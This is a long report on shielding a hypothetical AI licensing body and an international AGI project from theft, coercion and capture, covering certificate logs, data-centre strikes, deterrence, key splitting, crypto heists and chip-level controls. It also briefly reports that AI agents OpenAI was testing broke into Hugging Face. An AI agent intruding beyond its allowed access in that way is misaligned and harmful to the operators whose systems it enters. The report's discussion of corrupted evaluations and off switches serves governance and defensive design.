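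A hacker entered DigiNotar's public web servers in June 2011 and from there reached the machines that signed certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that all of these machines belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. On 10 July the hacker used this access to issue a certificate for Google's sites.

To use the certificate, an attacker also had to intercept traffic between users and Google, which somebody did in Iran. The interceptor diverted Gmail users to its own server, which presented the false certificate, and their browsers accepted it. The interceptor could then read passwords and messages before passing the traffic on to the real Gmail, and most users saw nothing unusual.

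DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it found, but missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. In late August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. The browser had shown it because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of the authorities Google used. Fox-IT eventually counted at least 531 false certificates. It also found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the one for Google.

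The hacker had also damaged the records, so DigiNotar could not list everything its machines had signed. Browser makers could not block only the false certificates, so they had to stop trusting the company altogether. This hurt the Dutch government, whose websites relied on DigiNotar. The government took over the company's operations, and Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands to give officials time to switch. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

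Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, and published its specification in 2013. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs, which return signed promises to include it. Chrome has required these promises for all new certificates since 2018. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

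The logs' design prevents operators from rewriting them without being detected. A log computes a short fingerprint of every certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains at the top. Changing any old entry would change the top fingerprint, which outsiders have already recorded. To prove that a certificate is among a million others, the log has to supply only about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

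In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued without Google's permission. Symantec said employees had created it during internal testing. The logs let Google find the certificate without relying on a user to notice a warning, although they had not prevented the mistake. By contrast, DigiNotar's false certificate for Google had gone unreported for seven weeks.

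### Lessons for a body that certifies AI

The Licensing Office could publish every licence in a similar log, together with a fingerprint of the approved model and the board's vote total. A thief with the signing key could still forge a licence, but developers would reject it if it wasn't in the log. If it was in the log, board members would see a licence they had never voted on.

A website owner such as Google wants to find false certificates in its own name, whereas a developer with a forged licence benefits from it and will keep quiet. The office would therefore have to pay somebody to compare the log with the board's minutes, or rely on competitors and member states to do so.

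A log also doesn't protect against an attacker who corrupts the tests. If someone alters the results so that a dangerous model looks safe, the board will approve it in good faith, and the log will record a genuine licence. This is a serious risk for a body that runs other people's models on its own machines, because outside material can carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues regard reliably detecting hostile content in outside data as an unsolved problem. The best protection is probably to have a second laboratory repeat a random selection of the tests on separate machines.

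Certificates for chips would be easier to check. If each AI chip carried a signed certificate confirming that it had certain built-in limits, a thief with the signing key could pass off unrestricted chips as compliant. A public register would expose some forgeries, because the same serial number might appear in two data centres, or the certificates might outnumber the chips the factory made. The register would also reveal how much computing power each owner has, so states might insist on hiding the owners' names.

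DigiNotar's customers could buy new certificates from its competitors, but developers would have no alternative to a sole licensing body. If thieves copied the body's key, developers would have to either stop work until it had a new one or go on trusting suspect signatures. The body could shorten the interruption if it had already created a spare key, stored it in another country and told developers how to recognise it.

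### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quoted the company as confirming that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck". A drone that landed nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to stop intruders, but these are not meant to stop drones.

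Iran was retaliating with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American military bases, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A data centre can therefore be harmed because of the country it is in, which can also harm a governance body that rents its machines.

AWS had prepared for ordinary failures. It divides each region into at least three zones with separate buildings, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one fails, the others can take over. If each of three zones had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year once every 8,000 years on average. But failures in a war are not independent, because drones can easily fly 100 kilometres and the same attacker can hit all three zones.

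AWS's Bahrain region lost one availability zone in March and a second in April, after which the whole region became unavailable. In September AWS said it could restore neither the Bahrain region nor one of its three zones in the Emirates. The damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a status update that Reuters saw. Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

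Most customers fared better, because after the first strikes AWS had urged them to move, and those in Bahrain had several weeks to do so before the second zone failed. In the Emirates, most resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach, according to a company statement reported in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). A governance body could likewise survive the loss of its building if it kept up-to-date copies of its data on another continent. This is cheap and fairly safe for licences, test records and public logs, but riskier for model weights.

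A project that builds advanced AI cannot easily move, because it needs a vast number of chips in one place and may find no spare capacity elsewhere. Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates is reconsidering the design of a large AI data centre for this reason, with options including dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings.

Some attacks on shared infrastructure are digital and do not come from states. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that many other developers rely on. A governance body that downloads models or testing tools from such a platform could lose access to them, or receive altered versions, because of an attack aimed at someone else.

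### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that if a major power tried to build AI that could dominate its rivals, they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this should deter every major power from trying.

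Sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and might escalate to missile strikes on data centres and power stations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a standoff based on these threats to arise by itself, since AI projects are easy to disrupt. They wanted governments to stabilise it by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of their AI projects to avoid panic.

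The theory depends on whether a rival would gain from sabotaging a project. Let *p* be the chance that the project will let its owner dominate the rival, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L the rival's loss from being dominated, and C its loss from carrying out the sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if p × s × L is greater than C. If L is 1,000, C is 100 and *s* is 50%, the rival should act once it estimates that *p* is above 20%. If the project moves underground and *s* falls to 20%, the rival should wait until its estimate of *p* exceeds 50%.

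Critics doubt that a rival could estimate *p*. Progress may depend on a new method that spies never hear about, and there is no agreed sign that an AI project has become a threat. A rival might therefore strike a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, reply that nuclear powers also leave their thresholds vague, which makes opponents careful. They also argue that thousands of people work on frontier AI, so foreign governments will hear of a major advance. The second argument will weaken as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people are involved.

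Other critics doubt that sabotage would work for long. A developer with copies of its weights could restart elsewhere, and might hide its next project better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret. Supporters can answer that a delay of even a few months gives governments time to negotiate. The Gulf strikes give both sides some support, because drones put an entire cloud region out of action for months but most customers moved elsewhere.

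The most serious objection is to C, because an attack on American or Chinese territory could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. Defenders of the theory reply that sabotage can start small, and that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, but those two countries were already at war. The Gulf strikes also took place during a war, so they show that countries at war will attack data centres, but not that threatening to do so would deter anyone in peacetime.

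The risk of sabotage to a central AI project depends largely on who belongs to it. If the project excludes China, for example, China has the same reason to sabotage it as to sabotage an American company's project. If every major power is a member and can see what the project is doing, *p* should be low for all of them. A member that suspects others of controlling the project could still conclude that *p* is high.

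### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that one author posted on an online forum in 2026, applies this kind of deterrence to a central body. A new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, the only places where anyone could develop advanced AI. Its executive could act quickly, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s forerunner of the European Union.

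The proposal also gives member states several ways to stop the organisation. Roughly 30% of them, acting together, could switch off its computers remotely, although the author would accept a higher threshold. The sites would be far from towns, and in extreme cases a state with the means could destroy one with missiles. A missile strike doesn't depend on the organisation's own procedures, so it would still work if someone had captured the organisation and disabled the other checks. The author is unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

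The 30% rule makes it easy to stop a captured body, but also to blockade a sound one. Suppose the organisation has 20 members. If it falls under hostile control, each member has a 40% chance of noticing and being willing to vote for a shutdown. If it is sound, an outsider who wants to stop it has a 20% chance of winning over each member with bribes or threats. If the members act independently, the results are as follows.

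| Members needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a captured body | Chance that an outsider stops a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 87% | 20% |
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 58% | 3% |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 24% | 0.3% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much a small change in the threshold can matter. In practice, members would not act independently, because allies tend to vote together and several may depend on the same large state. An outsider that controls one bloc of six could then stop the organisation at will, or demand a larger share of the computing power in return for letting it keep running.

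A wrongful shutdown by remote switch does limited damage if the other members can reverse it within days. Damage from a missile strike lasts longer, as it did for AWS's customers in Bahrain. The proposal nevertheless makes strikes easier on purpose, with remote sites that reduce deaths and so lower C, and exposed buildings that raise *s*. If C in the earlier example falls from 100 to 20 and *s* rises to 80%, a state should attack once it sees a 2.5% chance that the body has become a tool of domination. A body that has to keep secrets could hardly persuade every government that the chance was lower than that.

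The same exposure would help a state that knows the body has not been captured. The state could threaten to destroy a site unless the body gave it more computing power or released a particular model, and the threat would be believable because it would be easy to carry out. Only a few members have suitable missiles, so this supposed check on the body would mostly strengthen states that are already powerful. An aggressor could also claim that the body had been captured, which can be hard for outsiders to confirm or rule out.

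Burying the sites would reduce this danger, but it would also protect the body if it came under hostile control. Members would still have some leverage, because a bunker needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips from outside, and they could withhold these without destroying anything. However, the host state could do this most easily, and could also use its control over supplies for blackmail.

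Each remote switch needs some connection to a network that SL5 would isolate completely, and a thief or an AI agent could try to get in through that connection. A receiver that accepts only a stop command and cannot send anything out would be much safer than an ordinary data link, but anyone who obtained enough of the members' keys could still trigger it.

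## Splitting control among several key-holders

If the director of the hypothetical Licensing Office is the only person who holds its signing key, a kidnapper needs to coerce only her. The office can make her a less useful target by splitting the key among several people or governments, so that none of them can use it alone. The mathematics behind this is well established, but it doesn't guarantee that the holders are as separate as they look. Two cryptocurrency thefts and the master key of the internet's address system provide evidence on how separate holders are in practice. For AI there is only a proposal, and the odds calculated for it below use invented numbers.

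### How to split a secret

An office that keeps its only key in one safe can lose it in a fire, but keeping copies in nine safes gives a thief nine places to try. Using padlocks to split control among several people is impractical. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

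Shamir, a cryptographer, replaced the padlocks with a *threshold scheme*, in which any k of the n holders can act together, but fewer than k cannot. His method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on.

Suppose the secret key is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a straight line that starts at height 5, with a random slope. If the slope is 3, the line reaches height 8 after one step, 11 after two and 14 after three, and each holder receives one of these heights as a share. The first and third holders together can see that the line rises by 6 in two steps, or 3 per step, so they go back one step from 8 to get the secret, 5. The first holder alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can start at any height.

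With ordinary numbers, a single share still reveals something about the secret. If the slope is a positive whole number, for example, the first holder knows that the secret is below 8. Shamir avoids this by counting as if on a clock with a prime number of hours. On an 11-hour clock, numbered 0 to 10, the shares become 8, 0 and 3. Every possible secret now fits the first holder's share with exactly one slope. A secret of 2 needs a slope of 6, for instance, and a secret of 9 needs a slope of 10. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and the first holder can't narrow them down with any amount of computing power.

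To require three holders instead of two, the dealer draws a parabola. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method is the same.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line from the same starting height and having the holders destroy their old shares. A thief who copied one share before the replacement and another after it has points from two different lines, which together reveal nothing about the secret. The dealer can also give some holders more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so the president can sign alone if three shares are needed.

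Each share is as long as the secret, so splitting two terabytes of model weights among nine governments would produce 18 terabytes of shares. It is simpler to encrypt the weights and split only the short key that unlocks them.

### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir imagined a company in which three executives insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, signs a cheque and then destroys the key. The device holds no secret when idle, but the whole key exists inside it briefly during each signing, and anyone who has secretly altered the device can keep a copy.

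Threshold signatures remove that moment because each holder uses its own share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into a whole one. A toy version of RSA, a common type of signature, shows how this is possible. The secret key is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. To sign the message 2, the owner raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128 and leaves a remainder of 29. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 29, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

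The key, 7, can be split into 3 and 4, with one part given to each of two holders. The first computes 2³ = 8 and the second computes 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the results gives 128, and therefore the same signature, 29, without anyone reassembling the key. With numbers this small, an onlooker could work out each holder's part from its result, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with numbers of the usual size.

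Practical schemes combine this idea with Shamir's, so that any k holders are enough. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so no dealer ever sees the whole key. A simpler alternative is to give each holder a separate key and have a computer count the valid signatures, as both cryptocurrency systems described below did. An attacker needs the same number of holders either way.

### The trade between takeover and blockade

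An outsider who controls k of the n holders can do whatever the key allows, which is a takeover. For a blockade, the outsider must control n − k + 1 holders, leaving only k − 1, too few to use the key. Holders who have died, lost their shares or cannot be reached also count towards a blockade, so one can happen without an outsider.

In a scheme with n key-holders, the number needed to seize control and the number needed to block action add up to n + 1. Requiring one more signature to act therefore reduces the number needed to block by one. Shamir presented this as an advantage, because the designer can give a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to stop it. The designer can raise both numbers only by adding holders. A three-of-five scheme takes three holders to seize and three to block, while a five-of-nine scheme takes five for each but has four more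 holders to protect.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

The philosopher William MacAskill published the most concrete plan for splitting control of advanced AI, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, with Forethought in January 2026. The project's founding members would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

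The members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Other countries that agreed not to compete would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

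Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving the United States 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale, though companies that buy shares would get no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill thinks it would accept nothing less. The central idea is that other countries can get most of the benefit from real influence over only a few decisions.

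Those few decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the principles it must follow. Each would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Half of the data centres would be on American soil and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible" and, in the footnotes, suggests using Shamir's scheme or something similar.

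The voting rules are weaker than they look. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the founders' separate consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the treaty counted only shares that carry a vote, the United States would hold two-thirds by itself and could change the treaty alone. Under both the plan and the draft treaty, the other countries cannot pass anything without the United States. An outsider who controlled the American vote would therefore control ordinary decisions and could block all the important ones, whatever happened to the split weights.

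The treaty is also temporary, like Intelsat's first arrangements. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members began negotiating their permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Members would negotiate the permanent AGI terms when the United States might have the most to gain from leaving.

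MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong. He calls the note work in progress, does not plan to develop it further, and says he has become more hesitant about an international project since writing it. He also lists ways other governments might push the US to join, including withholding chipmaking machines and threatening cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, so a body designed to resist coercion might itself be created through coercion.

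### The odds with nine founders

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider has a 10% chance each year of compromising any given founder, by hacking it or by coercing the officials who guard its share, and that the nine chances are independent. There are 84 ways to choose six founders from nine, so the probability that the outsider compromises exactly six is 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, or 0.0061%. Adding the cases in which the outsider compromises seven, eight or nine brings the annual risk of a takeover to 0.0064%.

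The plan's threshold of six is one of several that the founders could choose.

| Founders needed to unlock the weights | Chance of takeover | Founders needed to block | Chance of blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 6 (the plan) | 0.006% | 4 | 0.83% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 0.00001% | 2 | 23% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 1 | 61% |

Requiring six key-holders to agree is reasonable if a takeover is much worse than a blockade, as it would be with AGI. Requiring seven would reduce an already tiny takeover risk but make a blockade about six times as likely.

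The off switches need their own threshold, which the plan doesn't specify. An outsider would have a 5.3% chance of being able to halt the project if any three founders could halt it, and a 61% chance if any one founder could. The strategy described earlier with a 30% shutdown rule involves the same choice, but with more members.

The plan would also let six other founders unlock the weights against the wishes of the United States, which might refuse to accept this. The designers could require consent from the United States and any five of the other eight founders. This would lower the risk of a takeover only slightly, to 0.004%, but raise the risk of a blockade to 10.5%, because an outsider could then block the project by compromising the United States alone.

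The founders also need to replace the shares regularly. If they kept the same ones for five years, a thief could collect them one at a time. The thief's chance of having copied any given share would grow to 41%, and the chance of having at least six would be about 11%. If the founders replaced their shares every year and destroyed the old ones, the chance of a thief getting six usable shares at any point in the five years would be about 0.03%.

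All these figures assume that the founders fail independently. The Five Eyes countries cooperate so closely that one event, such as a flaw in a shared communications system, might compromise all five. Suppose the chance of such an event is 2% a year. If it happens, the outsider needs only one of the remaining four founders, and has a 34% chance of getting at least one. This common-cause failure raises the total risk of a takeover to about 0.7%, roughly a hundred times as high as before. The risk of a blockade rises from 0.83% to 2.8%.

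The event could also be political. If Washington wanted to unlock the weights for its own purposes, it might put pressure on its four intelligence partners, and would then need one more vote from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, all military allies. Splitting the weights is mainly meant to prevent this kind of unlocking, but it gives the least protection against it.

A better rule might require that the six consenting founders include at least three of those four countries. With the same invented numbers, the takeover risk would fall from 0.7% to about 0.01%, but the blockade risk would rise from 2.8% to about 7%. Choosing holders with different allies and suppliers can matter more than requiring another signature.

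### The Ronin theft

Ronin is a network that Sky Mavis built for players of its online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, players could move money in and out through a "bridge" that released funds once five of nine validators (computers that check transactions) had signed. On 23 March, thieves used five validators' keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars, worth more than $600 million in total according to OCCRP's *Game Developer to Investigate Theft of $650 Million in Crypto*.

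Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran the fifth validator the thieves used. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Breaking into Sky Mavis therefore gave the thieves all five signatures they needed.

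If each operator had the invented 10% risk from the previous example, thieves would have had a 0.09% chance of obtaining five keys from nine independent operators. With four keys at Sky Mavis, they needed to breach only that company and one of the other five validators, which raised the chance to 4.1%. The forgotten permission raised it to 10%, the same as if Sky Mavis had held a single key to everything.

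Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The American government later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Sky Mavis promised to repay its users, partly with $150 million from investors.

Ronin then raised the threshold from five to eight of nine, which meant that two missing validators would stop withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest, which suggests that eight would have been hard to sustain. The company blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators helps only if separate organisations run them, since a single break-in at one company could compromise every validator it runs.

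### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), at least three people had to approve each transfer from the affected account. Bybit's signers themselves approved the transfer that caused the loss, so the thieves did not need to collect keys one by one.

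Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how Bybit's signers all worked through the same outside service, Safe{Wallet}, which the attackers had compromised. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that every signer saw the same false screen, with the correct address on it (Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*). If each of three signers had an independent 10% chance of being deceived, all three would be deceived once in a thousand attempts. But these signers all relied on the same screen, so one deception was enough, and requiring ten signatures would have added little protection.

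Each signer also had a separate hardware device on which to check and approve the transfer, but according to an expert cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved it without checking the full details there.

Founders of an AGI project could make the same mistake. A request to unlock the weights would presumably come with an explanation from the project's staff of which model it covers, which machines will run it and why. If the nine governments have only that explanation, whoever writes it can deceive all of them at once. Each founder would need its own experts and its own equipment, preferably from different suppliers, to check what it was authorising. This would be slow and expensive, and a small founder such as New Zealand might be tempted to rely on an ally's check instead, which would leave the two key-holders with only one independent check between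 them.

### The internet's root key

The best long-running example of split control protects the internet's address system, which turns names such as un.org into the numbers computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that the answer it receives is genuine. Computers verify each level of the system using the level above it, and they verify the top level using a single root key.

An ICANN contractor keeps the root key in sealed devices at two guarded sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to be present before anyone can switch on a device and use the key. Seven other people hold shares of a second key, which protects the backups, and five of them must cooperate to recover that key if it is lost. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, its contractor or Verisign, which holds the key one level below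 the root key.

These thresholds suit different dangers. At the 10% risk used above, there is a 2.6% chance that at least three of the seven officers are compromised, which is enough for a takeover, but only a 0.02% chance that at least five are, which is enough for a blockade. A shortage of officers therefore seldom stops routine signing. The operators can accept the higher risk of a takeover because three corrupt officers would still have to enter a guarded building and use the device in front of staff and other witnesses. For recovering the backup key, a blockade is more likely than a takeover, which makes sense for something that people should rarely do.

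The officers and share-holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. They usually meet four times a year for a signing ceremony that anyone can watch online. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer explains that outside witnesses help maintain public trust. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the ceremonies have supplied signatures for every quarter from mid-2010 to the end of 2025.

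The pandemic brought the system closer to a blockade than any attacker has. It kept the key-holders from travelling in 2020, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. Spreading the holders across the world protects them against any one government, but it left the ceremonies more exposed to closed borders.

The operators responded by signing ahead. The April 2020 ceremony and the next one, in February 2021, each produced signatures for three quarters instead of one. The current policy allows this in a disaster if the responsible organisations agree and keep the unused signatures under guard. The reserve keeps the system running when the key-holders cannot meet, but whoever guards it can release the signatures without asking the key-holders again. An AI body could likewise prepare renewals for models it had already approved, but it could hardly prepare licences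 for models that nobody had yet tested.

Replacing the root key took much longer than planned. The operators had meant to switch in 2021. After the pandemic, they generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the devices holding it were near the end of their supported life. They switched keys on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, with reports of problems in some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Before the switch, people involved in the work had described the process as smooth and predictable in CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

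A master key for AI licences could follow this arrangement closely, but an off switch could not, because the policy allows for 30 days' notice of a ceremony and a dangerous model might have to be stopped within minutes. Both guarded sites are also in the United States, in Virginia and California. If the American government occupied them, the officers could refuse to cooperate and the devices could destroy the key if someone tampered with them. That would prevent a takeover but could leave the system unable to sign.

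### What split keys cannot protect

A computer cannot run a model while its weights are encrypted. Once six founders have agreed to decrypt them, the machines in the data centre hold a complete working copy, and no founder can withdraw its consent. A split key therefore protects weights only in storage and in transit between sites. In a project that runs its best model all day, the weights would seldom be in either state, and the company hired to run the model could steal them without any founder's cooperation.

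One partial answer from current research is *confidential computing*, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, after sending the key-holders a signed message that identifies the program it is running. The founders could then unlock the weights for only one approved program. However, they would have to trust the chipmaker's signature, and the SL5 draft noted that makers of commercial AI chips do not promise security against physical attacks on the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that stopping theft by determined states may also take government help. At half of the project's sites, that help would come from the government that the split weights are meant to restrain.

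In another approach, the parties never put the weights together. Suppose one weight is 5, and two parties hold it as 8 and −3. If the input is 4, they compute 32 and −12 separately, and the sum is 20, the same as 4 × 5. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplications like this. Other steps cannot be split as simply, so the parties have to exchange messages to compute them. A frontier model would need so many messages that the known methods are far too slow for everyday use.

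The founders could instead place different layers of the model in different countries, so no site had all the weights. This is much faster, but the model can run only if every site works. With nine sites and the same invented risk, an outsider could stop it 61% of the time.

Split keys also do not help if the host state sends soldiers into a data centre where the model is already running. MacAskill's answer is the off switches, but these would work only if the other founders noticed in time and their signal got through cables that the host controls. Chips that need continual permission to run would stop even if the host cut the cables, but they would also stop if permission failed to arrive for any other reason.

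MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared off switches. He describes a milder idea from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the project's chips and can destroy its own chips at any time. If the United States owned half and the other eight founders owned a sixteenth each, an outsider who compromised one of the eight could destroy about 6% of the computing power. That would give the outsider much less leverage for blackmail than a switch that stops everything.

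If the United States seized the data centres, the other founders could together destroy half of the chips, but the weights would remain on the American half. The United States would still have AGI, at perhaps half the speed. The slowdown might be enough to deter a seizure if a rival were close behind, but the plan is meant to ensure that no rival exists.

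## Controls built into AI chips

A control built into AI chips would keep working even if a host government seized the data centre, because seizing the building does not change what its processors will run. It could also relieve a central body of some of the work that most exposes it to coercion. If a chip cannot carry out a forbidden training run, nobody has to order the developer to stop, so outsiders have less to gain by coercing the person who would have given that order.

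No chip yet has the full set of controls described here. The evidence consists of design papers, an essay and a manufacturer's objections, and most of the calculations use invented numbers.

### How a guaranteed chip would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, contains the most detailed design. It addresses the problem that rival states want a neutral inspector but cannot find one they all trust. Its proposed "flexHEG" mechanism would do part of the inspector's work inside the hardware.

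The AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with sensors that detect tampering. One kind of sensor is a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect an attack, a circuit wipes the chip's secrets, including the private key the chip uses to sign statements about itself. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again. This circuit is separate from the other electronics, so no message from outside can trigger it.

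The enclosure also contains a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor, which monitors the data and instructions going in and out. It can encrypt a model so that only approved chips can read it. It can also sign a statement that training used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

The owner can use the guarantee processor just to produce such statements, or the processor can enforce a ruleset, a program that blocks forbidden work, such as training above a set amount of computation. Enforcing a computation limit requires careful counting, because thousands of chips may share one training run. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.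 Petrie and Aarne (2025) solve this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by having each chip pass on a list of how much work every chip has done.

A developer might also stop training just below the limit and feed the half-trained model back in as if it were new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could hold back outside data for perhaps three months unless an auditor approved it.

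The ruleset has to change as AI changes. The guarantee processor accepts a new version only if it carries valid digital signatures from enough of the people or governments entitled to approve it. It can also require a new version at regular intervals, such as every three months, and stop the AI chip if none arrives.

The choice of signers determines who governs the chip. If only the owner can sign, the chip mainly lets the owner make promises that others can check, though the owner could also bind itself to a rule for a fixed period. If a national regulator signs, it can impose rules on every chip in its jurisdiction and perhaps abroad. If a quorum of states must sign, no single government can change the rules, and an outsider who wants to change them has to coerce several governments.

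### What a coercer gains from each design

Suppose the hypothetical Licensing Office can remotely switch off the world's AI chips, which otherwise keep running. An outsider who takes over the office could halt a competitor's data centre within seconds and demand payment to restart it.

However, a chip's owner can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network. The switch therefore works poorly against anyone determined to evade it and well against honest owners, who stay connected, which makes it more useful to a blackmailer than to a safety regulator.

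For this reason, Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of off switch. The chip runs only while it has a valid licence, so the controller can stop it by not issuing another. A licence is a small file that someone can deliver on a memory stick, so the method also works on chips with no internet connection.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each licence allows a certain amount of computation instead of a period of time. A central authority could refuse to renew the licence if someone moved the chip to a prohibited country or if its owner came under new export controls. That power is useful for enforcement, but also for coercion. In June 2026 a letter from Washington was enough to shut down two AI models worldwide. With chip licences, a similar letter could stop foreign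 data centres from running any model.

An outsider who controls the licence key can also approve their own forbidden work. Like the false certificates that DigiNotar's machines signed, these licences would have valid signatures, so the chips would accept them.

If nobody can change a chip's rules after manufacture, there is no controller to coerce. This is the advantage Schelling saw in being unable to comply. The researcher David Dalrymple's original flexHEG idea came close to a fixed ruleset. The rules could change, but built-in limits would prevent some changes, such as making chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably not feasible in early versions, because the unchangeable part would have to be free of errors from the start and its designers would have to define precisely something as vague as a "backdoor".

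Fixed rules also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to train a model of the same ability, so a limit that was strict when the chip was made could be far too loose a few years later. If an attacker finds a flaw, nobody can repair it.

| Design | If a coercer controls the keys | If a coercer silences the controller | How an owner might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
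| Remote off switch | Can stop chosen chips at once | No chip can be stopped | Block the stop command |
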